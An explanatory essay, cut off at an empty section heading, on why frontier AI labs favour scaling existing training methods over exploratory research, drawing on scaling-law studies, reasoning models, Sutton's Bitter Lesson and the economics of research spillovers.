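# Why frontier AI labs favour scaling existing methods over fundamental research

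## What labs scale, and what fundamental research would mean

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They all use much the same method. Each lab trains a very large neural network to predict text and other data, trains it again on tasks that people or software can score, and then lets it work at length on a problem before it answers. Since about 2020 the labs have put most of their money and computing power into scaling up and refining this method, and much less into looking for a different one. Some pioneers of the field think the method will stop producing better models, but the labs can answer that it has kept producing them.

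### The current recipe

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many numbers, called parameters or weights. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

Pretraining comes first. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, sets out the loop. The network predicts every token in a sequence from the tokens before it, a formula measures how badly it did, and an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the weights so that the true sequence becomes more likely. The formula is the pretraining loss. For a text of T tokens it is

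$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka illustrates the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.25 after reading the first three words, that token adds −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, to the sum. At a probability of 0.5 it would add only 0.69, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Labs often quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

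Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that predicting text produces intelligence, and that the many other techniques in modern AI mostly harness it.

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of the start-up Safe Superintelligence, explained how it works to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever*. The model takes thousands or even hundreds of thousands of steps towards solving a problem. A grader then scores the solution, and that score becomes the training signal for every step. On a long task, the model therefore learns nothing until it submits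 a solution, which means this training uses a lot of computing power.

The last part of the recipe happens after training. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it can use more or less computing to do this. OpenAI's o1 brought the technique to the public in September 2024. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported an average of 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o and 74% for o1 with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and generating 1,000 attempts and ranking them with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. Part of the gain therefore came from training, and part came from using more computing to answer each problem.

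In July 2026, the start-up Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Inkling* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) reports that the model has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for any one token, and was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. A common rule of thumb estimates compute, the amount of arithmetic that training takes, at six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 1.1 × 10^25 operations for Inkling's pretraining. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each. That figure includes RL, according to a later clarification relayed by the forum user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

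### Scaling, refining, exploring

A lab with this recipe can spend its next billion dollars in three ways, which people tend to conflate when they argue about "scaling versus research".

A lab can scale, which means putting more compute, data or parameters into the same procedure. GPT-4.5 is a clear example. Toby Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, describes it as one more tenfold step in pretraining, which OpenAI then quietly retired. Although the model didn't last as a product, the step did improve pretraining loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the loss chart that OpenAI published in November 2026 as showing GPT-4.5 about level with the much later GPT-5.5.

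A lab can also do refinement research, which makes the recipe cheaper or better but keeps its main parts. Raschka's example is working out how much code to put in the training data, which he calls boring work that may still bring gains. Another example is the optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into changes to the weights. For years the usual choice was AdamW. With a newer optimiser, Muon, a model learns more from the same data, and Raschka notes in *Inkling architecture benchmark notes* that Thinking Machines Lab adopted it for Inkling. Inkling also has small extra filters that mix information between neighbouring tokens, but the lab published no test that isolates their effect, so outsiders can't tell whether they help. A lot of refinement consists of small changes like these, whose individual effects are hard to identify.

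Exploratory research looks for a method that might replace a main part of the recipe, with no guarantee of finding one. The example that comes up most is learning after deployment. A model's weights stay fixed once the lab releases it. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed started a company called Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they discuss a known obstacle called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old material when it trains on new material. Sutton calls it "totally curable". They aim to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, but nothing like it exists yet. When the interviewer objected that today's assistants already keep notes about their users and pick things up within a conversation,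 Sutton replied that the weights never change.

The other usual example is learning from far less data. Sutskever pointed out to Patel that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, and that a fifteen-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data a model trains on but understands what they know more deeply.

Sutskever also offered something close to a test for telling refinement from exploration. One improvement he expects is the value function, which estimates partway through a task how well it is going, so that the model need not wait for the final score. He thinks it would make RL more efficient, but that a lab could achieve the same results without it, more slowly. The weakness he calls fundamental is that models generalise much worse than people do. On this test, work is refinement if it saves compute, and exploration if it seeks something that no realistic amount of extra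 compute would achieve. The distinction blurs if a method's advantage grows with the size of the model, because at some size the method would achieve results that are impractical without it.

### Where reasoning models belong

People disagree about whether o1 came from scaling or fundamental research. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, classes it as scaling. According to the essay, OpenAI used RL to make a language model search for answers in its chain of thought, which was the simplest available way to add search. This let OpenAI scale the compute used when the model answers questions, as well as the compute used in training. OpenAI's charts fit this reading, since o1's exam scores rose smoothly with both more RL and more thinking time.

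Sutskever is less sure that putting large amounts of compute into RL counts as scaling. He told Patel that he "wouldn't even call it scaling", because the useful question is whether labs could use that compute more productively. If someone finds an entirely different way to train models, he said, it becomes "a little bit ambiguous" whether labs that use it are scaling or just using their resources.

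If o1 counts as scaling, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 vindicates scaling, but if it counts as exploration, the same progress shows a frontier lab exploring and gaining a great deal from it. Mowshowitz concludes from the loss chart that this progress came almost entirely from the later stages of training and the shift to reasoning, with GPT-4.5 the exception. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and links this loosely to reasoning models and RL. The caution is warranted, because April was five months before o1's release.

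Most of the disagreement over how to classify the work on o1 goes away if it is sorted by date. Before the method worked, the project was exploratory or close to it. It could have failed, and even at release OpenAI wrote that the limits on scaling the method differed substantially from those of pretraining and that it was still investigating them. Once the method worked, longer RL runs were scaling and better graders were refinement. Because o1 kept the pretrained network and added to it, it is good evidence that labs will extend their existing methods, but much weaker evidence that they would abandon part of them.

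### From AlexNet to the end of 2026

The recipe grew out of exploratory work on small machines. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network for recognising objects in photographs, beat the older methods so clearly that the field changed direction. Sutskever, one of its three creators, told Patel that it ran on two GPUs, the graphics chips that now fill AI data centres. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design in which each token can draw directly on the others in the text. Sutskever said that no experiment in their paper used more than 64 GPUs. The transformer soon displaced an older design, the LSTM, and its lead widens as models grow, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay that reviews the evidence. This shows a weakness in Sutskever's test, because nobody could have seen the transformer's full value at the size where its inventors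 first tried it.

GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, followed in 2020. The first widely used scaling laws for language models, formulas that predict a model's loss from its compute, data and parameters, came out the same year. Sutskever dates the age of scaling from 2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and scaling turned from a research bet into a commercial race. Reasoning models arrived in 2024 and took most of the attention for about two years.

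Progress in pretraining then picked up again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of held-out code from its own codebase. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI and Anthropic both now have internal models that beat their best public models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's chart shows three such models, from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 describes the November one as a marked jump over Fable 5.2.

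So the current recipe was still improving quickly in December 2026, and anyone who argues that it has stalled has to explain these curves. But because the curves plot loss against date, they don't show which activity produced the improvement. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help distinguish the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods.

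### The Bitter Lesson

People in the industry who defend scaling usually cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that predates GPT-3. Sutton reviews 70 years of AI and concludes that general methods that use computation win in the end, by a large margin. In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost to the deep search that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Two decades later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that encoded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed features.

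Sutton's explanation is that researchers work as though the computing power available to them were fixed. If it were, building in human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a system, and it does help over a single project. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than one project. Systems full of hand-built knowledge are then too complicated to take advantage of it. Search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit, so Sutton would have researchers build in only those and let the system discover the rest.

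"The Bitter Lesson" compares one kind of research with another and doesn't imply that research is useless. The winning methods in its examples (self-play, statistical speech models, deep networks) all came out of research. Sutton has since told Sequoia Capital that "you need fancy algorithms", so long as they scale with computation. The essay doesn't specify which general method is right, so a lab that cites it for training a larger transformer is also assuming that the transformer recipe is the method to scale.

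Sutton doubts that premise. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that large language models exploit massive computation but also draw on human knowledge, in the form of everything people have written. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Patel asked why a language model couldn't serve as the starting point for such learning. Sutton granted that it could in principle, but said that in practice this approach has always turned out badly because people "get locked into the human knowledge approach". He admitted he was speculating about the psychology.

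That argument rests on a few cases Sutton chose, and o1 looks like a counterexample because RL on top of a model trained on human text produced a very large jump in mathematics. Sutton answers that mathematics is a special case, closer to pure calculation, whereas the physical world has to be learned by acting in it. The blog essay *Why frontier labs are scaling-pilled* takes the opposite side but reaches nearly the same central question, which is whether there are valuable fields where nobody can easily check an answer. It predicts that scale will beat cleverness where checking is easy.

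The same blog essay gives two reasons for the labs' choice. One is that scaling works best, since a company can manufacture chips on demand but not geniuses. The other is that scaling is easier to finance, since investors would rather back a predictable curve than a small chance of a brilliant discovery. Sutskever similarly told Patel that companies love the pretraining recipe because it is a very low-risk way to invest. Sutton's remark about people getting locked in is a third, less flattering explanation.

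Labs may scale because it works best, because it is most profitable, or because they are locked in. These explanations can all be partly true, but we would expect different evidence for each. If scaling works best, compute should explain most of the progress so far, and researchers with no stake in the labs should mostly agree with the strategy. If it is most profitable, labs should pass over research that they themselves think promising, because the result is uncertain or because rivals would copy it. If they are locked in, they should stay with existing methods even when an alternative looks both more effective and more profitable, because their chips, software and staff all fit the methods they already use.

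## Scaling experiments: why more compute is a predictable investment

Before a frontier lab starts a large training run, it can usually forecast the finished model's pretraining loss, a measure of how well the model predicts text. These forecasts rest on experiments that began in 2020, and they largely explain why scaling appeals to the people who pay for it, since few other kinds of research come with an estimate of the result. But more than once, loss has been a poor guide to how useful a model is.

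### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion, leaving out the parameters that store the vocabulary and word positions. The amount of text ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When a model had plenty of data and training time, its loss L followed a power law in its number of parameters N:

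$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

In a power law, every doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 2^−0.076 or about 0.95. Loss followed similar power laws for data and compute. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowered the loss by about 11%. The team saw no departure from these trends even at the largest scales it tested, though it noted that loss must eventually level off above zero.

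The early part of a training run also roughly predicted the rest. With the number of parameters fixed, changing a network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect, and a network with 6 layers came within 3% of one with 48.

That last result came from varying the proportions of a single design, so it doesn't rule out the value of researching network design. When the team compared the transformer with the older LSTM, the LSTM kept up on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. The choice of architecture did make a difference, and the experiments provided little evidence about architectures that nobody had invented yet.

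Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led this work, and Dario Amodei guided it. All three helped found and now help run Anthropic, one of the companies that depend on the returns to scaling they measured.

### Chinchilla and the price of a lower loss

A lab can also use a scaling law to decide how to divide its budget between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Labs followed this advice, and by early 2022 GPT-3 and DeepMind's much larger Gopher had each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

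Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in several ways. In the most intuitive one, they trained models of different sizes with the same compute budget. Small models had too few parameters to use all the data, large ones were trained on too little of it, and the loss was lowest somewhere in between. They repeated this for nine budgets and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in about equal proportion as compute increases.

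Part of the earlier error came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Labs normally lower it gradually during a run, and the final result is best when the decrease ends as the training data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their runs, so the loss they measured partway through a run was higher than a short run with its own schedule would have reached. This skewed the comparison between model size and amount of data. Many of their models were also very small.

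To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Forecasters had expected the best models to reach only 63.4% by June 2023.

The paper also gives a formula for the loss:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

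N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the added loss from limited training data. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants to the runs and published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

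In these symbols, the rule of thumb for training compute is 6ND. Roughly two of the six operations go on the network's prediction and four on backpropagation. With these figures anyone can price a model:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
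| 10 times Chinchilla's compute | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The first tenfold increase in compute over Chinchilla lowers the loss by about 0.07, and the second lowers it by only 0.05. These returns are poor by most standards, but the lab knows them before it spends the money.

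By the same formula, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on 700 billion tokens would have matched Gopher's loss with less than a third of its compute. Finding the right split between parameters and tokens was refinement research, and it saved more compute than most labs could have bought that year.

The original constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and found that the fitting software had stopped too early, that rounding the constants had biased the predictions, and that the stated margins of error were far too narrow. The refit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the worked example gives 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.92 with ten times the compute.

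That looks like a small change, and the rule of equal proportions still holds. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise found the guidance robust. But the estimate of E, the lowest loss that any amount of scaling could reach, has changed a lot. Chinchilla was 0.25 above E in the original fit and 0.16 above it in the refit. Two fits to much the same runs therefore give quite different estimates of how much further scaling could reduce the loss.

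Scaling laws are more fragile than their smooth curves suggest. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed over 50 papers and found that choices about training setup and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to replicate their results. The formulas are also still improving. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws, and on one large set of runs its error when extrapolating to other model sizes was about a third of Chinchilla's. But the two laws had nearly the same error on the most distant extrapolations in that set, which are the kind a lab most needs when planning a run larger than any before.

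### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4, and described it in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It trained a series of small models with the same method and fitted a curve of the form

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where C is compute and c plays the part of E. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the big run began, without looking at that run's partial results, and measured the loss on company code that it had kept out of the training data. The final loss landed very close to the curve.

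Suppose the full run cost $100 million. At the same price per operation, the largest pilot model would cost about $10,000. A manager could estimate the likely result for a tiny fraction of the budget and cancel the full run if the curve looked bad. Managers have no comparable way to forecast the result of an untried idea.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on a subset of coding problems, this time from models with up to a thousandth of the compute. It acknowledged that the method has limits. Larger models had been doing worse at judging whether a bet was wise given what the person knew beforehand, but GPT-4 reversed that trend. Labs also have little reason to publish forecasts that missed, so while this result is evidence that the method can work over a very long extrapolation, we can't tell from it how often the method works.

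### Does reinforcement learning scale as predictably?

Pretraining now accounts for only part of what a lab buys with its compute. OpenAI's charts for o1 showed smooth gains from longer RL and from longer thinking, but they gave no formula. The fullest public attempt at one is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, who spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on it. They fitted the model's success rate R on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

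$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the success rate before RL starts, and A is the ceiling that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the gain from R₀ to A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. (A and B here are unrelated to Chinchilla's constants.) In the paper's longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half well.

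This is a weaker kind of predictability. OpenAI extrapolated GPT-4's loss across a factor of 10,000 in compute, from small models to a large one. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated one run across a factor of two, on problems similar to those in training. Their curve also has a ceiling. A lab can raise it with a larger base model or longer answers, but can't exceed it just by training for longer. Some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings.

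RL may also need a larger proportional increase in compute than thinking time does to produce the same gain. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord compared the slopes in OpenAI's o1 charts and found that increasing RL compute raised the exam score about half as much as the same proportional increase in thinking time. A lab would therefore need about 10,000 times the RL compute to match the gain from 100 times the thinking time. His estimate comes from a couple of published charts of a first-generation model, so better RL methods may since have changed the numbers.

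The larger surprise was how well RL worked. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, which the report attributes to reasoning models. Pretraining laws could not have forecast this, because the gain came from a stage of training they don't cover.

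### Equal loss, unequal models

The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026, and Anthropic in December, show how much the laws leave out. Anthropic set them beside its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 gives the values from the charts:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
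| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Losses can be compared only between models from the same company. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each of the two companies measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

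GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on capability. Epoch AI notes that when it launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model can complete about half the time. If that held for Anthropic's version of the index, a 22-point gain would mean a time horizon about twenty times as long. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to RL. The loss chart could hardly have shown that improvement, because OpenAI measures the pretrained network's loss before RL begins, and longer reasoning doesn't lower that loss.

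OpenAI scaled up pretraining for GPT-4.5 and got a clearly lower loss than o3's, but GPT-4.5's capability score is 12 points lower, which complicates the view that scaling brings progress. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* had already raised doubts about such models in December 2024, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic would have released their largest models at a high price if the performance had been amazing. GPT-4.5 did improve at prediction, and its lower capability score may be because OpenAI never gave it the reasoning training that o1 and o3 had. The comparison shows that reasoning training was the better investment at the time, but not what it would have achieved when combined with GPT-4.5's larger pretraining.

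By 2026 labs were buying both, and loss and capability improved together. Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But according to Faisal, he concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of capability without limiting how capable the model can be. He was arguing against using loss alone to limit how fast AI advances. The guaranteed minimum is useful to an investor because it means that money spent on pretraining is unlikely to be wasted altogether, even if a rival gets more capability from the same loss.

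However, a given fall in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in capability. Capability growth sped up in 2024 while OpenAI's loss barely moved. In 2026 the loss began falling several times faster, but the Epoch index showed no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a hypothesis from METR's researchers that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a benchmark lets a model write at length and build on what it wrote.

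The laws also don't show which abilities will appear at which loss. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to the chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Yudkowsky overstates this slightly, since OpenAI had forecast a coding score for GPT-4. But a lab that pays for a known reduction in loss is still partly guessing what it will be able to sell.

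### Why new ideas struggle to pass the same test

A scaling law describes one training recipe, so a new method starts without one. To compare the new method with the existing one, a lab has to train it at several sizes and tune it at each, and the existing method has already had years of tuning. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) needed 400 runs to describe a recipe that was already known to work.

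Cheap tests can also give the wrong answer. For Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the Adam optimiser with a variant, AdamW. In their comparison, the AdamW model overtook the Adam model only about 80% of the way through training, but finished notably better. A lab that stopped both runs halfway to save money would have chosen the worse optimiser.

More often, small experiments overstate the benefit of a promising idea, which shrinks as the model grows. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested ten optimisers, including several whose inventors had reported them to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Some of that advantage came from comparing a carefully tuned new optimiser with a badly tuned AdamW. With fair tuning, the best new optimisers, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models of 100 million parameters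 but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A research manager who has seen a few such cases will reasonably discount the next promising result from a small model.

But a method whose benefit fades with scale in a study can still be useful in much larger models. Thinking Machines Lab used Muon for Inkling, which is several hundred times larger than anything in that study. The mixture of experts, a network that activates only some of its parameters for each token, is an even better example. In 2022 the best available scaling study suggested that its benefit diminished as models grew. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that this study had underestimated the benefit because it trained every model on the same number of tokens. By 2026 Inkling was using only about 4% of its parameters for each token. Labs that had trusted the 2022 curve would have dropped a method that later became part of the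 recipe.

Pretraining loss can't fairly measure some exploratory ideas, especially those furthest from current methods. Text diffusion trains a model to refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it token by token. According to 机器之心, this change can make pretraining loss look worse without making the model worse after RL. Pretraining loss also wouldn't capture the learning after deployment that Sutton wants, because labs measure loss with the weights frozen.

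Still, the history of the field seems to show that developing a good idea doesn't take much hardware. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two gaming GPUs. The largest model in the original transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs, using about 2.3 × 10^19 operations. Inkling's pretraining took roughly half a million times as many operations. Sutskever concludes that research needs some compute but nowhere near the largest amount anyone has, which seems right for the invention itself.

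Testing a new method at full scale takes far more compute now than it did in 2017. "Attention Is All You Need" estimated that Google's existing system had used about 2.3 × 10^19 operations on the same English-to-German translation task, roughly as many as the transformer. The transformer could therefore be tested at full size against the method it was meant to replace, and it clearly performed better. Scaling laws are of some help today, since a method that improves faster with compute should show a steeper line even among small models. But eight of those GPUs running for three and a half days would now provide only about two millionths of the compute used for Inkling. A lab that liked the results would have to pay for larger tests itself before it knew whether the advantage would last.

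## Economic theory: why a firm may choose the surer bet

A lab that tests a new method at full size pays the whole cost, but rivals who copy the method share the benefit. Economists have studied this problem since the late 1950s. Their theories give several reasons why a well-run company might choose scaling even when exploratory research would do more good overall, and a few why a large lab should explore anyway.

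### Ideas that rivals can use

Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, set out the basic argument in a 1959 paper, "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research". A company funds research as long as it expects to profit, and ignores benefits to others. Those benefits are especially large in basic research, because its results are often useful in fields where the company sells nothing.

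Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gave the argument its standard form. Arrow treats research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. Using a discovery in a product reveals at least part of it, and employees take what they know to their next employer. Copying a discovery costs almost nothing, so society would benefit most if it were free, but then nobody would pay the inventor. Research is also risky, and insuring a company against failure would weaken its incentive to succeed.

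Arrow concluded that free markets underinvest in research, most of all in basic research. Patents don't solve this. If someone discovers that a metal resists heat, a patent might let them charge for products that use the metal, but they can hardly charge another inventor for getting the idea to test similar metals.

The transformer is a well-known example in AI of one company's research benefiting another, since Google published the design and OpenAI built GPT-3 and ChatGPT on it. *Innovation* (Bryan and Williams, 2021) cites an estimate that the returns to society from research and development are at least twice the returns to the companies that pay for it. The estimate covers many industries and all kinds of research, so an AI lab's share of the returns could be quite different.

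### An invented example

In an invented example, a lab has one unit of money to spend. Scaling returns 1.3 for certain, and the lab keeps all of it. Exploration has a 10% chance of returning 20 and otherwise returns nothing, so it is worth 2.0 to the world on average. If the lab keeps only 40% of the gain from a discovery, exploration is worth 0.8 to the lab on average, so scaling is the better choice for the lab. Exploration becomes the better choice once the lab keeps more than 65% of the gain, since 0.65 × 2.0 = 1.3.

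Suppose there are five such labs. If all five explored independently, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Even if they were all looking for the same discovery, so that a second success added nothing, the world would gain 8.2 on average, compared with 6.5 if they all scaled. But each lab still expects to gain 0.8 from exploring and 1.3 from scaling, so all five scale.

The lab's interest differs from the world's only when exploration has between a 6.5% and a 16.25% chance of success. Below that range, scaling is the better investment for everyone, and above it the lab will explore without encouragement. The economic case that labs explore too little therefore depends on the odds of success, which nobody knows.

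Nelson came to think this problem was deeper than he and Arrow had realised. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he points out that researchers often don't imagine the path their work will take, so they can't put a probability on it. A manager choosing between scaling and exploration can therefore use a fitted curve to predict the results of scaling, but has to guess at the results of exploration.

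A lab can keep a larger share of a discovery's value by keeping the discovery secret. Suppose secrecy raises the lab's own gain from 8 to 14 but lowers the total gain from 20 to 16, because everyone else gets the method late. Exploring is now worth 1.4 to the lab on average, so it explores. The world gains 1.6 on average, which is less than it would gain if the lab explored and shared the discovery openly, but more than it would gain from scaling. Some secrecy may therefore be necessary for the research to happen at all.

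Secrecy also slows later research. Arrow notes that early in a field, researchers have little basis for choosing among lines of work, so it makes sense to start many and drop the weak ones as results come in. This works best when everyone can see all the results. Labs that hide their failures will repeat each other's mistakes. Secrecy also may not protect an idea for long. OpenAI didn't publish how it trained o1, but rivals released reasoning models within months.

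The example also assumes, too generously, that nobody can copy the gains from scaling. Fortune (2026) reports that cheaper competitors such as Moonshot's Kimi can close the gap with frontier models for a fraction of the cost through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If the lab kept only 80% of the return from scaling, or 1.04, it would prefer to explore once it kept 52% of the return from a discovery, instead of 65%. Spillovers favour scaling only to the extent that a new idea is easier to copy than a bigger model. The transformer clearly was easier to copy, but distillation narrows the difference.

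### Replacing a product that already sells

Arrow also compared a monopolist's incentive to invent with a newcomer's. If the invention is radical enough, a newcomer gains all the profit it brings, but the monopolist gains only the increase over its old profit. In a hypothetical example, a monopolist earns $4 billion a year from its current product and could earn $10 billion a year from a replacement. It would gain $6 billion a year from the invention, while a newcomer would gain $10 billion.

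This argument does not apply directly to frontier labs, because Arrow's monopolist has no rivals who can invent. He treated a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can break with inventions of their own, as closer to competition, and frontier labs are much more like that. If a rival would otherwise launch the replacement, the lab stands to lose its $4 billion anyway, so launching first is worth the full $10 billion.

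A scaled-up model also replaces the lab's previous model, so the loss of old profits discourages scaling as well as exploration. A lab would have more to lose from exploration only if a new method also reduced the value of its chips, software or staff skills. A method that ran badly on the lab's existing chips would do that, but a better way to train transformers probably wouldn't.

A less famous result in the same paper fits the labs better. If an invention modestly lowers the cost of making a product, the inventor can charge manufacturers a royalty equal to the whole saving, so customers pay the same price as before and the inventor gets all the benefit. If the saving is very large, the inventor earns most by letting the price fall so that more people buy, which gives customers part of the benefit. Arrow tentatively concluded that the market is biased against major inventions, even if nobody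 copies them. By the same logic, a lab might keep most of the value of a 10% cost saving from refinement research, but it would probably have to share the value of a radically cheaper method with its users.

### Nearer and surer returns

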